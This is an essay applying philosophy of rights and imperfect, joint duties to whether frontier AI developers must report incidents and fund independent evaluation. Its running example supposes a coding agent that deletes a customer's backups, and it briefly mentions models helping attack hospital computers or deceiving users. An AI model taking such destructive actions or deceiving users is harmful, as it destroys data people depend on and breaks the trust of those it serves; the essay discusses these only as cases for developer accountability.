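Kahn gives up the idea that human rights are claim-rights. On this account, calling something a human right means saying that governments should give it priority and that all moral agents have a weighty duty to help build a social order that guarantees it to everyone. Applied to AI, the account would give developers a reason to help design a common record and to support a law that creates one.

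This move makes it hard to say whom a failure wrongs. Da Silva (2024), in *In Defense of Claim Rights*, contrasts two complaints. Someone who cannot get a vaccine they need can plausibly say that they are wronged, but less plausibly that the state wrongs them in particular by having no public health programme. Da Silva wants to keep claim-rights but loosen their requirements. Several parties may be able to fill the role of duty-bearer, provided the claimant can say what must happen and why at least one member of a specifiable set must do it for that claimant. Frontier developers form such a set, but it is harder to explain why any of them must publish a report for one member of the public in particular.

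### A right to be considered

Amartya Sen suggested that human rights require everyone to give "reasonable consideration" to what they could do to help. Collins raises two objections to using this idea to defend rights to goods such as food. First, a duty to consider helping someone matches a right to be considered, not a right to food. Second, Sen's duty leaves so much latitude that people could not tell what others owed them.

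Collins accepts the first point and tries to repair the second. Each person has a claim on every agent, whether an individual or an organisation, that the agent do three things for each basic good:

- deliberate reasonably about what, if anything, it should do to help secure the good for that person;
- avoid treating that person inequitably in the deliberation;
- carry out whatever measure it concludes it should take for that person.

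The agent doesn't have to think of everyone by name. It may use shortcuts, as long as these do not put anyone at an unfair disadvantage.

To remove the latitude, Collins adds four rules for choosing a measure. The agent must reasonably believe that the measure will bring someone closer to having the good, that taking it would not be wrong, and that no other available measure has a higher expected value. If several measures tie, or the agent cannot compare them, it must choose between them at random. Collins imagines someone who could tutor disadvantaged children instead of writing a novel, or give money to a deworming charity instead of buying paints. If this person cannot rank tutoring against donating, choosing one on a whim would disregard the value of the other, so they must in effect roll a die. They then owe the chosen measure to the people it would help.

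Collins designed the right for goods such as food and education, but one can try applying it to incident data. A developer whose agent deleted a customer's backups would have to consider whether to publish an account, warn its rivals privately or do something else. If it never considered this, it would wrong everyone. If it concluded that it ought to publish but kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, it would wrong the people the account would have helped.

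Rettig objects that billions of people lack the time, education or information for such deliberation, so it cannot be everyone's duty. This matters little for a frontier developer, which can pay staff to deliberate. Rettig also objects that the right is merely procedural, whereas people expect a right to food to involve actual assistance. This objection applies to AI almost unchanged. A user who wants to test an agent for the same fault needs the report, and knowing that the developer thought carefully before withholding it is little help.

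Rettig's last objection is that nobody can tell whether an agent has deliberated properly. Collins had anticipated this by pointing out that a detective who snoops around a home without good reason violates the owner's right to privacy even if nobody finds out. Rettig answers that people at least know what conduct would violate privacy, while the quality of someone's deliberation is hidden in their mind. Companies are somewhat easier to judge, because they record their decisions in minutes and emails. But outsiders can rarely read these records, and a user who had only the right to be considered would need a further right to inspect them.

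### Whoever will be appointed

In MacCormick's inheritance case, the children have a right to the estate before anyone has the job of handing it over. MacCormick points out that this right already has an effect, since the law gives preference to a person with a right in a solvent estate when an executor is confirmed. The right is therefore hard to dismiss as one that the children will only have later.

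Kramer tries to find a duty-bearer who is already present. On his reading, the children have a right against everyone that nobody interfere with the distribution of the estate. Jonker thinks this leaves something out, because the statute can also be read as giving the children a positive claim that someone distribute the estate. On Jonker's reading, they hold that claim against whoever will be appointed executor.

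O'Neill could accept this reading without conceding much. Scots law has a procedure for confirming an executor, and the children can look to it for someone to claim from. An institution has settled how the duty-bearer will be chosen, even though no one has been named yet.

One could likewise say of AI that whoever will be appointed to keep the common incident record has a duty to keep it. But there may be no body with the power to appoint someone and no rule about who is eligible. Perhaps nobody will ever hold the post, in which case the duty would never belong to anyone.

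Jonker's defence of claimants who may never exist does not help here. In the example of the locked door, the thief may never come, but the householder who must turn the key is real. A duty to an indefinite claimant can still guide the person who bears it, but if the bearer is indefinite and no one will be appointed, there may be nobody for the duty to guide. It may be true that anyone who becomes keeper of the record will have a duty to keep it, but that requires nothing of any developer today.

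An event, like an appointment, can determine which particular party a description refers to. Suppose that whichever developer's agent next deletes a customer's files has a duty to explain what went wrong. No developer knows yet whether it will have this duty, but all of them can prepare by keeping good logs, and the incident will determine which one has it. An indefinite duty-bearer therefore makes more sense for reports on single incidents than for a common record or a common fund.

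### What a member of the public could demand

Lena runs a small accounting firm and lets a coding agent manage its files. She hears that another company's agent has deleted a customer's backups. No law yet specifies who must report the incident, and she has no contract with the other company.

Lena can demand that the company not lie to her about what happened. Everyone can refrain from lying to everyone else, so O'Neill's objection does not affect this claim. If the agent had deleted Lena's own files, she might also have a claim to compensation.

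Her claim to a published report is less clear, but the usual argument against such a claim is weak here. A doctor who treats one patient has less time for others, but a developer can inform everybody with one report, so it could owe that report to every member of the public and still be able to fulfil the duty. If the same company trained the model and built the product, there is also little doubt that it should write the report.

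Lena's main difficulty is the one Etinson raises. The company might tell her that the deletion was not serious enough to report, that a two-line notice is enough, or that it will publish something next year. Without a rule on these points, she will struggle to show that any of these answers breaches a duty. She has a better case for a minimum, such as a prompt warning if the company knows that the agent she uses has the same fault. Even then, she has to show that the company owes the warning to her, and the will and interest theories may differ on that.

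Suppose instead that one company trained the model and another built the product. Each can tell Lena to ask the other. She could follow Da Silva and argue that at least one of them must explain the fault. But until that duty is assigned, neither has clearly failed her by staying silent.

Lena's position is weakest if she asks for a common record that covers the whole industry. Any of the largest developers could probably afford to start one, but each can ask why it should be the one to do it, and she can give no reason that does not apply equally to its rivals. If Collins's right extends to AI safety, Lena can demand that every developer consider starting a record or contributing to one. If the state bears the duty, she can demand that her government appoint someone to keep the record.

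Lena can also criticise a developer that shares nothing. If sharing the lessons of failures is an imperfect obligation of O'Neill's kind, a company that never does so acts wrongly, and anyone may point this out. But Lena could not release a company from this obligation, or insist that the company meet it by reporting the deleted backups. A company could reply that it had already published accounts of other failures, just as the doctor told her patient that she had spent the day treating other people.

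## The view that each developer holds the duty and chooses how to meet it

The doctor's answer is good if she has treated as many patients as she should. A developer that gives Lena the same kind of answer accepts that it has a duty and claims to have met it elsewhere. If developers' duties work like this, it was a mistake to search for a missing duty-bearer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would each have a duty to support independent evaluation and another to share the lessons of incidents. Each company can make its own decisions, so nobody needs to assign these duties to one of them. Google could not excuse itself by pointing out that Meta could pay, because Meta's payment would fulfil only Meta's duty.

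This view also meets Rettig's demand that a duty should guide somebody, since every developer knows that it must do something. But a developer may not know what to do, when, or how much, and a duty that leaves all of that open could require nothing.

### Three tests

Schroeder proposes three tests for any theory of imperfect duty: Specification, Latitude and Imperfection. To pass Specification, a theory must identify precisely what the duty-bearer has to do. Morality either requires an action or does not, so a duty sets a minimum for acceptable conduct, which goodness and virtue don't need to do.

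The test of latitude uses two cases that Peter Singer made famous. In one, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a shallow pond at the cost of a $250 suit. In the other, the same person can give lasting relief to someone starving abroad by sending $250 to Oxfam. Singer thinks the two duties are equally strong. People who believe in imperfect duties usually think that the passer-by must save the child but need not send Oxfam every spare $250. Schroeder isn't certain that they are right, but wants a theory to make the duty to aid less onerous in some way than the duty to rescue, and to leave some choice about it.

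The last test is to distinguish imperfect duties from perfect ones in a way that explains why people can often do more than an imperfect duty requires, and why doing more often has moral value.

The first two tests are hard to pass together because a precise duty seems to leave no choice. Defining imperfect duties as those that lack a claimant or enforcement does not help, since a duty to give Oxfam $1,000 costs the donor $1,000 even if no one can claim the money or enforce the duty.

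### Unspecified amounts, lists and quotas

On the simplest theory, an imperfect duty doesn't specify when one must act or how much one must do. It requires a developer to support evaluation, and nothing more specific. Schroeder's objection can be illustrated by asking whether the developer must give at least $1 million or may give less. If it may always give less, whatever the sum, it has no duty to give anything. If there is a minimum it must give, its duty is simply to give that minimum, and it has no more choice about the amount than a borrower has about how much to repay.

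This argument is a little too strong, because a duty with a vague boundary can still have clear breaches. In Schroeder's own example, donating one per cent of one's income is plainly too little, though few people could name the exact percentage that is enough. Similarly, a developer that had billions of dollars in revenue but spent nothing on outside evaluation for five years would be in breach wherever the boundary lies. But a developer that spent a modest sum could dispute indefinitely whether it was in breach.

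A developer that must give a fixed sum can still choose the evaluator and the month, and perhaps give something other than money. The theories that Schroeder considers the most popular rely on such choices. According to one, an imperfect duty is a duty to do at least one thing on a list, such as giving $1,000 to Oxfam, giving $2,000 to the Red Cross or volunteering for 50 hours at a food bank. According to another, it is a quota, which requires a certain number of acts from a set, such as supporting three evaluations in two years. Both theories specify exactly what the duty requires and leave a choice, so they pass the first two tests.

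In 1967, Michael Stocker argued that nearly every duty can be met in more than one way. Someone who must give Mary $500 can hand her a hundred $5 notes or five $100 notes, write a cheque, or pay the money into her account. They can use either hand, and smile or scowl as they do it. *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations* (Salam, 2014) quotes Roderick Chisholm making the same point about a ten-dollar debt. Even if the debtor must hand over one particular note, it can face up or down. So if having alternatives makes a duty imperfect, repaying a loan is an imperfect duty too.

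Stocker and another philosopher, George Rainbolt, reply that only some alternatives count. Choosing between Oxfam and the Red Cross seems to matter in a way that choosing which hand to use does not, but Schroeder notes that both philosophers admit it is tricky to say why. Rainbolt suggests that the difference between perfect and imperfect duties is "a matter of degree", with perfect duties leaving less latitude. Salam objects that one can't always rank duties by latitude. Suppose one developer must pay exactly $10 million to any evaluator it likes, while another must pay one named evaluator whatever amount the developer thinks reasonable. The first can choose the recipient and the second can choose the amount, so it is unclear which has more latitude overall. Even a complete ranking would not show where imperfect duties begin.

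The contrast between overpaying a debt and giving more to charity suggests another way to draw the line, by asking what happens when somebody does two things on the list. A developer that pays for an evaluation and also lends computing power has supported evaluation more than it had to, whereas a debtor who pays Mary twice has not repaid her any more fully. This test would also group a promise of either dinner or theatre tickets with debts, even though the promise leaves a choice.

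The third test matters less than the other two for assigning a duty. A company that must do one of three things by a fixed date has a definite duty and a real choice about how to meet it, whether or not philosophers agree to call the duty imperfect.

### Passing up an occasion

Thomas Hill thought that imperfect duties differ from perfect ones in letting people pass up an occasion to fulfil them, provided that they are ready to act on others. A borrower, for example, cannot skip one repayment because they are ready to make others. Hill accepted that every duty requires judgment about when it applies and leaves some choice about how to carry it out.

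Walter Schaller's example of Alice, which Salam uses against Hill, shows that this goes too far. Alice is walking home when a small child stumbles into a wading pool. Her willingness to help someone else next week does not permit her to leave the child. Salam therefore makes the weaker claim that an imperfect duty sometimes lets people pass up an occasion in this way, while a perfect duty never does.

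A developer's freedom would have the same limit. The developer might turn away an evaluator who wants to run a routine test in the autumn and invite another in the spring. But if the evaluator has found signs that a model already in use is helping people attack hospital computers, an invitation in the spring would come too late.

### A duty to have a policy

Hill was interpreting Immanuel Kant, who thought that imperfect duties apply first of all to a person's maxim, the general policy on which they act. Kant imagines someone who decides never to help anybody. A world in which everyone followed this policy is conceivable, but Kant argues that no one could rationally will it, because they might need help themselves. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, points out that this argument rules out a policy of never helping without showing which policy to adopt instead. Kant wrote that "no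 specific limits can be assigned to what should be done".

Kant's interpreters disagree about how much freedom this leaves. Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld think people must help whenever they have the opportunity, unless another duty prevents it. Galvin thinks they may sometimes decline in order to pursue their own interests. He cites a footnote in which Kant defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in the interest of inclination, which suggests that an imperfect duty does allow some. Galvin also argues that a policy of helping except when it is too burdensome can pass Kant's test, because someone who wills that everyone follow it accepts that help will be uncertain but does not will that nobody help them.

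The disagreement would matter to a developer that turned evaluators away. On the strict reading, it could refuse them access to protect its users' private data, but not to launch a product sooner. On Galvin's reading, it could refuse for either reason, as long as its general policy was still to support evaluation.

A related theory holds that people must cultivate a disposition, such as being charitable. For Schroeder, one attraction of both theories is that people too poor to give anything can still fulfil the duty by being prepared to help. A start-up that could not afford to pay evaluators might likewise fulfil its duty by being ready to open its models to them.

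But these theories still face the problem of precision. A disposition to give $1,000 is different from a disposition to give $2,000, so the theories need to include a standard for which one people must have. That disposition must also lead people to rescue the drowning child every time while leaving them some choice about giving to Oxfam, which is the difference a theory of imperfect duty was supposed to explain.

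Stohr (2011), in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, describes a similar clash between Kant's account and the common-sense view that people must sometimes help. *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?* offers a Kantian reply, arguing that distress is part of what establishes the duty to help and so also guides how the duty applies to particular cases. If this is right, Kantians can treat emergencies as special without adding a separate rule. The reply does not settle how much a developer should spend on evaluation in an ordinary year.

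Kantians could also combine a policy with a quota by requiring people to adopt a policy of doing a certain amount. Schroeder finds this implausible, but it is more plausible for a company than for a person. A board can resolve that outsiders will test every major model before release, and anyone who has the resolution can check whether the company followed it. If the board resolves only to "support independent evaluation", the company could keep that policy for years while always giving other spending priority.

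### Money, access or computing power

Suppose each frontier developer must support independent evaluation every calendar year, in one of three ways it chooses. It can pay an evaluator $10 million, give a team of evaluators the same access as its own safety staff for three months, or lend evaluators a stated amount of computing power.

On 1 March, nobody can say which of the three options a particular developer must take. A company that refuses an evaluator's request for access has not yet breached its duty, since it may be planning to pay instead. But if it has done none of the three by the end of 31 December, it has breached its duty, even though it never had to do any particular one. An outsider who knows what the company did that year can establish the breach without knowing which option it would have chosen.

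Small changes in the wording can make the duty much easier to evade.

| What the developer must do | When it is in breach | What it may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Support independent evaluation | Clearly only if it does almost nothing for years | Form, amount and time |
| Do one of the three things at some point | Never, as long as it could still act | Which one, and when |
| Do one of the three, or something comparable, by 31 December | If it has done nothing comparable by then, which it can dispute | Which one or what substitute, and when in the year |
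| Do one of the three by 31 December | If it has done none of them by then | Which one, when in the year, and whether to do more |

Without a deadline, the company can always promise to act later. If the duty allows comparable contributions, the company can offer a conference grant or a series of blog posts and argue that this was enough. The last version prevents both and still leaves the company a real choice.

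Each option also needs a minimum contribution, because a developer that can satisfy the duty by lending a few idle chips at night has little reason to do anything harder. Access needs a definition too, such as a list of the models and documents that evaluators may examine. Without one, a company could count a guided tour as access. Brinkmann (2015) notes in *Disjunctive duties and supererogatory sets of actions* that the same action can be one of the alternatives for more than one duty. A rule would have to specify whether a developer that lends computing power to a university can count it towards both evaluation and a separate promise to support academic research.

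*Making Room for Options* (2010) gives a reason to deny that a developer must choose the best option. Only reasons that criticise the alternatives can create a requirement, whereas a reason for one particular way of fulfilling an imperfect duty merely counts in its favour. If evaluators have enough money but too little access, access might teach them more than money would. That would be a reason to grant it, but a company that paid would still have done its duty. If the payment would make the evaluator financially dependent on the company, that is a criticism of paying, and the list should exclude such payments.

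Charity is a poor guide to how freely developers should choose their evaluators. Kant allowed people to favour those close to them when deciding whom to help, and Salam defends this by arguing that a world that values friendship is richer than one that does not. Timmermann would toss a coin instead, to keep out prejudice. A developer that favours evaluators it is friendly with may get a more lenient examination, which would defeat its purpose. It would be safer to let the developer choose what to contribute and have somebody else choose the evaluator.

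Developers need even tighter limits on their choice of which incidents to report. Under a quota of five reports a year, a developer could publish its five least embarrassing incidents and leave out any in which backups were deleted. A donor who chooses which five people to help has still helped five people, but a record of failures is misleading if the companies choose which failures go into it. A useful minimum would specify which incidents a company must report, such as every case in which an agent destroyed a customer's data, and leave the company some choice about format and technical detail.

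None of the theories sets an amount, such as $10 million, or a deadline, such as 31 December. They can support the judgment that a wealthy developer acts wrongly if it does nothing for years. A more exact minimum has to come from another source, such as a law, a contract or an agreement among the developers.

### Whether the separate efforts are enough

Even if the duty sets an exact minimum contribution, every developer can meet it while evaluation remains badly underfunded. Suppose adequate evaluation of frontier models costs $100 million a year and four developers each pay the required $10 million. Evaluators are then $60 million short, although no developer has breached its duty.

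The companies' choices can also leave needs unmet, even when each company's duty allows its choice. All four might lend computing power to evaluators who have plenty of it but too few staff. Or all four might pay for tests of whether their models help with cyberattacks, while nobody examines whether the models deceive their users.

Raising the minimum to $25 million would cover the cost if all four companies paid, but that figure comes from dividing the total by four. Nothing about Google's duty, considered on its own, explains why it should pay $25 million rather than $10 million or $50 million. If a fifth developer reached the frontier and the total stayed the same, Google's equal share would fall to $20 million, although nothing about Google had changed. And if Meta paid nothing, evaluators would be short of money again, while the companies that had paid could say they had done everything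 their own duties required.

The common incident record raises a similar problem. Four developers could each publish a full and honest report on their own website, in four formats that are hard to compare. Each would have fulfilled its duty to publish, and none would have a duty to combine the reports. Schroeder, who finds the theories of individual duty unsatisfactory for other reasons, suggests that a group can hold an imperfect duty. If so, the developers as a group could have a duty to produce the whole record or to meet the whole cost.

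## The view that developers hold the duty together

If the developers hold a duty as a group, each company's share depends on the amount of work and the number of companies sharing it. This would explain why Google's share could fall if a fifth developer arrived. The duty to produce a common incident record, for example, would be a joint duty, which several parties hold together, and Google's own duty would derive from it.

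Joint duties raise a problem that separate duties do not. If one of four companies does nothing, it is unclear whether the other three must also do its part of the task.

### Ten rich islanders and ten poor ones

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that people who have done their share of a common duty do not have to make up for those who haven't. In one of his cases, which Schroeder retells, ten people on a desert island have plenty of food and ten have very little. Eight of the rich each feed one poor islander, which leaves two of the poor close to starving. Cohen says that if these two are to blame anyone, they should blame the two rich islanders who gave nothing. The other eight still have food to spare, but they have each done what they would have to do if everyone did their part.

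Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, reached a similar conclusion while defending utilitarianism against the charge that it demands too much. Murphy objects instead that it makes unfair demands on people who comply when others do not. Murphy treats helping others as a collective responsibility and divides it in whatever way does the most good. Under Murphy's Compliance Condition, other people's failure to comply must not increase what morality demands of those who do their part.

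*Against Collective Consequentialism* (DiGiovanni 2012) breaks Murphy's rule into three steps. You imagine a world in which everyone complies, estimate how well off you would be in it, and then do as much good as you can in the actual world without becoming worse off than that. The rule therefore limits how much you must sacrifice rather than how many people you help. Suppose each of four developers should lend two engineers to a common incident record, and one lends none. Cohen would let the other three stop at two engineers each. Murphy would too, unless they could do more without further sacrifice.

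Cohen had two arguments for stopping there. Pomona College's *Cohen on responsibility* (2013), a teaching handout, reconstructs one of them. Suppose a generous islander lets a mean one let a poor one starve. Cohen thought it doesn't follow that the generous islander has let the poor one starve, because letting works more like "parent of" than "greater than". If A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C, but your parent's parent is not your parent. A critic can reply that the charge against the generous islander doesn't depend on this chain, since the generous islander has spare food and could hand it to the poor one directly.

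Cohen also argues that if everyone accepted that conscientious people must cover any shortfall, others would be tempted to give nothing. DiGiovanni answers that this is an empirical question, and that people may give more when they see others giving generously. Cohen's worry seems more serious for companies that compete, because a developer that defaults can spend what it saves on getting ahead of its rivals. That is a good reason to penalise the defaulter, but a weaker reason for the others to leave the work undone, especially if somebody outside the industry will suffer as a result.

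### Two children in a pond

Megan and Nick are walking past a shallow pond in which two children are drowning. Megan runs in and saves one of them, but Nick keeps walking. If each has a duty to save one child, Megan has done her share, and on Cohen's and Murphy's views she may go home and leave the second child to drown. According to Schroeder, both philosophers accept this result but seem to wish they could avoid it.

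Murphy can avoid it in some cases, because his rule requires Megan to save the second child if doing so would leave her no worse off than she would have been with Nick's help. DiGiovanni rules out this reply by giving the rescuer an expensive watch. Saving one child ruins only the rescuer's shoes, but saving both ruins the watch too. With the other person's help, the rescuer would have lost only the shoes, so Murphy's rule permits letting the second child drown to save the watch.

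Schroeder mentions the even stranger consequence that Murphy's rule requires no help from people who would be better off than they are now if everybody did their duty. They are already below the level the rule guarantees them, so they would not even have to throw a life preserver to a drowning child. If the rule extended to companies, a careful developer losing customers to careless rivals might have no duty to support evaluation at all.

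It is unfair that Megan has to do Nick's work. But *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* replies that people in desperate need should not have to suffer for other people's failings either, and that they stand to lose much more than Megan does.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts that the extra work is unfair to Megan but blames Nick, not the principle that requires her to go back. On this account, Nick wrongs the children by failing them and wrongs Megan by dumping his part of the rescue on her. She must save the second child if she can do so without too great a sacrifice, and she can complain to Nick afterwards. Finley assumes that people have some duty to make up for defaulters and leaves open how much it can require them to sacrifice.

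Saying that Nick "expects" Megan to save both children can obscure what he does wrong. He may predict that she will, but this doesn't entitle him to leave the work to her. Similarly, a developer that correctly predicts that its rivals will maintain the incident record without its help still has to do its share.

In another of Finley's cases, six children are drowning and three swimmers are nearby, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones points out that if she had helped and Smith had not, the first swimmer would still have had to save three, so she has added nothing to that swimmer's burden. Smith can say the same. Finley replies that each of them contributed to the burden, much as each vote contributes to a landslide victory that would have happened without it. If both had been as willing to help as they should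 have been, the first swimmer would have saved only two.

Even if Megan must do more than her share, that doesn't settle whether anyone may force her to. Stemplowska's *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* describes two positions on this in the debate about protecting refugees. One is that doing more is a humanitarian obligation that nobody may enforce. The other, which Stemplowska has defended, is that the duty to make up for those who don't do their share is enforceable under certain conditions.

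### The painted house

Schroeder thinks that Cohen and Murphy mistakenly assume a group's duty divides into members' shares with nothing left over. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol play in a piano trio and often rehearse at David's house, which has an excellent piano. In return, the trio agrees to paint the house. Alice falls ill just before the work starts. Bob and Carol each paint a third of the house, then tell David to complain to Alice about the rest. David can answer that all three owe him a painted house, and that none of them may rehearse there until it is finished.

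The trio can divide the work however it likes. Bob and Carol may have persuaded Alice to join by promising that she would only ever do a quarter of any task, or the three may roll dice. Illness might excuse Alice for staying away, but if she stayed away because she dislikes painting, Bob and Carol could blame her for letting the trio down. The trio would still have let David down, and he could complain to all of them without first working out which member was at fault.

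This suggests an answer to Collins's objection that it would be unfair to condemn three developers that shared everything because a fourth shared nothing. The three may have to answer for the incomplete record, as Bob and Carol have to answer for the unpainted wall, even if they are not at fault for the fourth's silence.

But the trio made an agreement with David, and the developers have made no such agreement with the public. If the four companies signed a joint pledge to publish a common record, outsiders could treat them roughly as David treats the trio. Without a pledge, anyone who holds this view has to explain why the group has a duty at all.

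Schroeder considers whether a group's duty to help comes from people's need or from the group's responsibility. If need is enough to create a duty, it creates one for every individual who can help, as well as for groups, so the group's duty does not make anyone's individual duty lighter. Schroeder prefers the second explanation, that a group has a duty because it caused a hardship, failed to prevent it or agreed to deal with it. For example, one person's effect on the climate may be negligible, while a country's is large.

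The comparison with developers is imperfect because a single frontier developer can cause serious harm by itself, and would then have its own duties regardless of the group's. The case for a joint duty is stronger when companies create a problem together. For example, each may release models sooner than it would like because the others do, and no single company creates that pressure.

### From the group's duty to the members' duties

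David's complaint does not determine how much more Bob has to paint. Schroeder thinks this depends on the group's plans. If someone driving to the bank to repay a loan finds the road closed, they have to look for another route. A group likewise needs a back-up plan, including for when a member does not do its part. Murphy thinks moral principles determine what this plan must be, whereas Schroeder thinks the group has to choose one.

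A group's choice does not always follow from its members' opinions. Suppose three developers are deciding who should keep a shared incident record. One wants a nonprofit, another a university and the third a government agency, and each rejects the other two. All three agree that one of these bodies must keep the record, yet a majority votes against each option. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List, Pettit and others proved that no way of combining members' judgments can meet certain plausible conditions and also guarantee a consistent result. Schroeder concludes that there is no fact about what a group's plan is until its members do something together, such as debate the options and vote again.

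If a group has reasonable plans, its members must follow them, including the back-up plans. If a plan could not work, or treats some members very unfairly, Schroeder thinks the members should act as if the group had no plan. For instance, large developers could not vote to make the smallest one do all the work.

Megan and Nick never agreed on a back-up plan. But once Nick had gone, any reasonable plan would have required Megan to save the second child, because nobody else could do it in time, so she has to save the child. Famine relief is different, because there are several reasonable ways to respond when people give too little. A society could offer them incentives, tax them or ask the existing donors for more. Until it chooses, it is undecided whether Megan has to give most of her income, so she does not have to. But if every reasonable plan would require her to give a little more, she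 must give at least that much.

Developers could face either kind of case. Suppose two companies discover that their agents share a fault that deletes backups, and one of them decides to keep quiet. The other could warn both companies' customers with a single notice. Any reasonable plan would probably include this, so the second company should publish the notice, even though half the work belongs to its rival. If a company merely refuses to help maintain the common record, the others could do its work, publicise its refusal or ask a government to compel it. Until they choose among these options, none of them can say exactly how much extra it has to do.

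Schroeder thinks that as long as the group fails in its duty, even members who have done everything required of them are party to a moral failure and have a duty to help the group get organised. A company that has published all its own incident reports would still have to propose rules for a common record and press other developers to adopt them.

### Duties without a decision procedure

Schroeder assumes that a group can have obligations beyond those of its members. This is easier to accept for a trio that has played together for years than for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have no shared procedure for making decisions. Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith deny that a group without such a procedure can have duties.

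In *Collective Obligations*, Wringe defends the opposite view with an everyday example. Two people, A and B, share an office, and the roof starts to collapse. Somebody has to email the person in charge before a passer-by gets hurt. A can describe the damage but can't use email, while B can use email but knows nothing about roofs. They can send a useful warning together, but neither can do it alone. Wringe claims that the pair has an obligation to send it, and that this explains why A has to dictate the message and B has to type it.

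Wringe then imagines that A and B had each other's skills. B would now have to dictate and A would have to type, but the pair would have the same obligation. Wringe concludes from this that the pair's obligation is more basic than their individual ones.

Wringe finds it unnatural to say instead that A and B each have a basic duty to cooperate with anyone who can help prevent the harm. That description suggests that A first notices a problem and then looks for a helper, but A and B are in the same building and share the problem from the start. This argument relies on what thoughtful people without philosophical training would say about the office case, and Wringe grants that such judgments can be wrong.

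The office case resembles Lena's position when one company makes the model and another makes the product. The first company understands the model, while the second has the records of what the agent did, so neither can explain the incident alone. On Wringe's view, this does not excuse them, because they have an obligation to explain it together.

Wringe argues that a group can have an obligation if it is capable of becoming an agent. This is his reply to the objection that obligations require action, so only something that can act can have one. His condition still excludes arbitrary collections, such as the group of the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, the footballer Zinedine Zidane and Wringe's young son. Another philosopher, Tracy Isaacs, holds that a group that could become an agent has only a potential obligation until it does. Wringe objects that a member could then escape the obligation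 by keeping the group from organising. A developer, for instance, could escape any joint duty by blocking every proposal for an industry body.

Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, accepts that only agents can have duties but argues that they can hold some duties jointly. In her example, five strangers witness a car accident. Two of them keep other cars away from the wreck, one calls the police and an ambulance, and two pull out the driver and give first aid. None of them could save the driver alone, so none has an individual duty to do so. They have no rules or decision procedure, so they are not a group agent either. Schwenkenbecher concludes that the five individuals hold the duty together, just as two people can perform a dance together without creating another being that dances.

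Wringe and Schwenkenbecher therefore disagree about who would be at fault if the strangers walked away. Wringe would say that the group had failed in its obligation and that its members had failed in the individual duties that come from it. Schwenkenbecher would blame only the individuals, for failing in their joint duty. Her view is more convenient for somebody who wants to complain, since they can send a complaint to Google or Meta but not to the set of frontier developers.

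Schwenkenbecher also rejects Wringe's earlier argument that some obligations fall on humanity as a whole. Wringe compared these to children's obligation to be quiet in a theatre, which their parents must make sure they meet. Schwenkenbecher replies that parents can have a duty to teach their children good manners, but nobody can have a duty that someone else do something.

Schwenkenbecher thinks people act jointly only if they share a goal and believe that the others will contribute to it. For example, five million people act jointly if they belong to a campaign and each cuts carbon emissions as a contribution to its goal, but not if each does so privately, without thinking about the rest. Schwenkenbecher thinks humanity has no joint duty to end poverty or limit climate change, because the world's people are too many and too scattered to form a shared goal. This obstacle is practical, so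 smaller groups may still have such duties.

### Waiting for the others

A member of a group has little reason to contribute to a joint effort if the others won't. Schwenkenbecher therefore holds that a member must contribute only until it has reason to believe that the group has reached its goal, or that too few of the others will do their part. If the joint effort is hopeless, the member may still have to do something less effective, such as calling the police when a bystander cannot stop an attack alone.

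This condition could make joint duties too easy to escape. If three companies each announce that they won't contribute, each gives the other two a reason not to, and so they release one another from the duty. Schwenkenbecher answers that a member who could persuade the others must try to, within reasonable limits.

Even if three companies are all willing to join, none will if each waits for the others to join first. Robert Goodin proposes that each company also commit to act if the others have promised to act on condition that it does. Once all three have made this commitment, each promise's condition is met, and no company has to act without assurance that the others will too. Schwenkenbecher thinks that a member who commits to less than this fails in its duty.

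Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, asks what a member of a group must do when it cannot tell whether the others will act. Suppose that only the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards can remove him, and only by killing him. The guards cannot plan together because of the emperor's spies. Each guard suspects that the others share his disgust with Caligula, but a guard who attacks without support will suffer horribly. Aas thinks that the guards as a group ought to kill the emperor, but that no guard has to strike first.

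Two of these guards might be equally unsure that the others will act, but only one would join an attack once he was confident of support. Aas excuses only that guard. A member must either do its part, or be both reasonably unsure that the others will do theirs and ready to act once it becomes sure enough.

Finley reaches a similar verdict about a poisoned man whose antidote has two ingredients, one held by Jones and the other by Smith. If Jones rushes over with hers and begs Smith to do the same, she is not responsible when Smith refuses and the man dies. If neither is willing to give up their ingredient, both are responsible, even though neither could have saved him alone.

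Being ready can involve more than waiting for a signal. Aas considers the German officers who might have overthrown Hitler but did not know whom they could trust. Suppose they could have found one another only by deceiving the secret police, which their code of honour forbade. If they had a duty to overthrow Hitler together, they also had to be ready to give up that part of the code.

Aas then conjectures that, in general, a group has a duty to do something if and only if its members have a duty to be ready to do their parts once they are confident enough of the others, and the group would be likely enough to act if they were all ready. Strangers on a beach can pass this test if they could save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. They would fail it if the water were full of sharks, if too few could swim, or if they had no common language for organising the chain.

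### Four companies that know one another

The members of a group can themselves be groups. Schroeder allows that group agents can belong to larger groups with obligations, and Aas considers whether the major powers had a duty to act together against Germany in the 1930s. One can therefore apply both Schwenkenbecher's conditions and Aas's to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Condition | Common incident record | Common fund for evaluation |
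|---|---|---|
| **Schwenkenbecher:** the companies are able to act jointly | Met | Met |
| They share a goal | Not clearly met | Partly met, since Anthropic favours pooled funding |
| Each believes that the others will contribute | Not clearly met | Not clearly met |
| **Aas:** each company is able to be ready | Met | Met |
| Each has enough reason to be ready | Probably met | Depends on the cost |
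| If all were ready, they would probably act | Probably met | Less certain, since they must also agree on shares |

The companies are much more like the five strangers at the accident than like the whole of humanity, because they are few, know who the others are, and have staff who could negotiate with one another. All four also took part in METR's pilot, which shows that they can work with the same evaluator. But each may have joined for its own reasons, like the people who privately cut their emissions, so the pilot doesn't show that they acted jointly.

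The lack of a clear common goal does not excuse the companies. Schwenkenbecher requires a shared goal and mutual trust for joint action, but if the members could establish these without great difficulty, their duty includes doing so. Four companies could find out within weeks whether they agree on a common record. A company also can't easily claim good reason to doubt that its rivals would contribute if it has never asked them.

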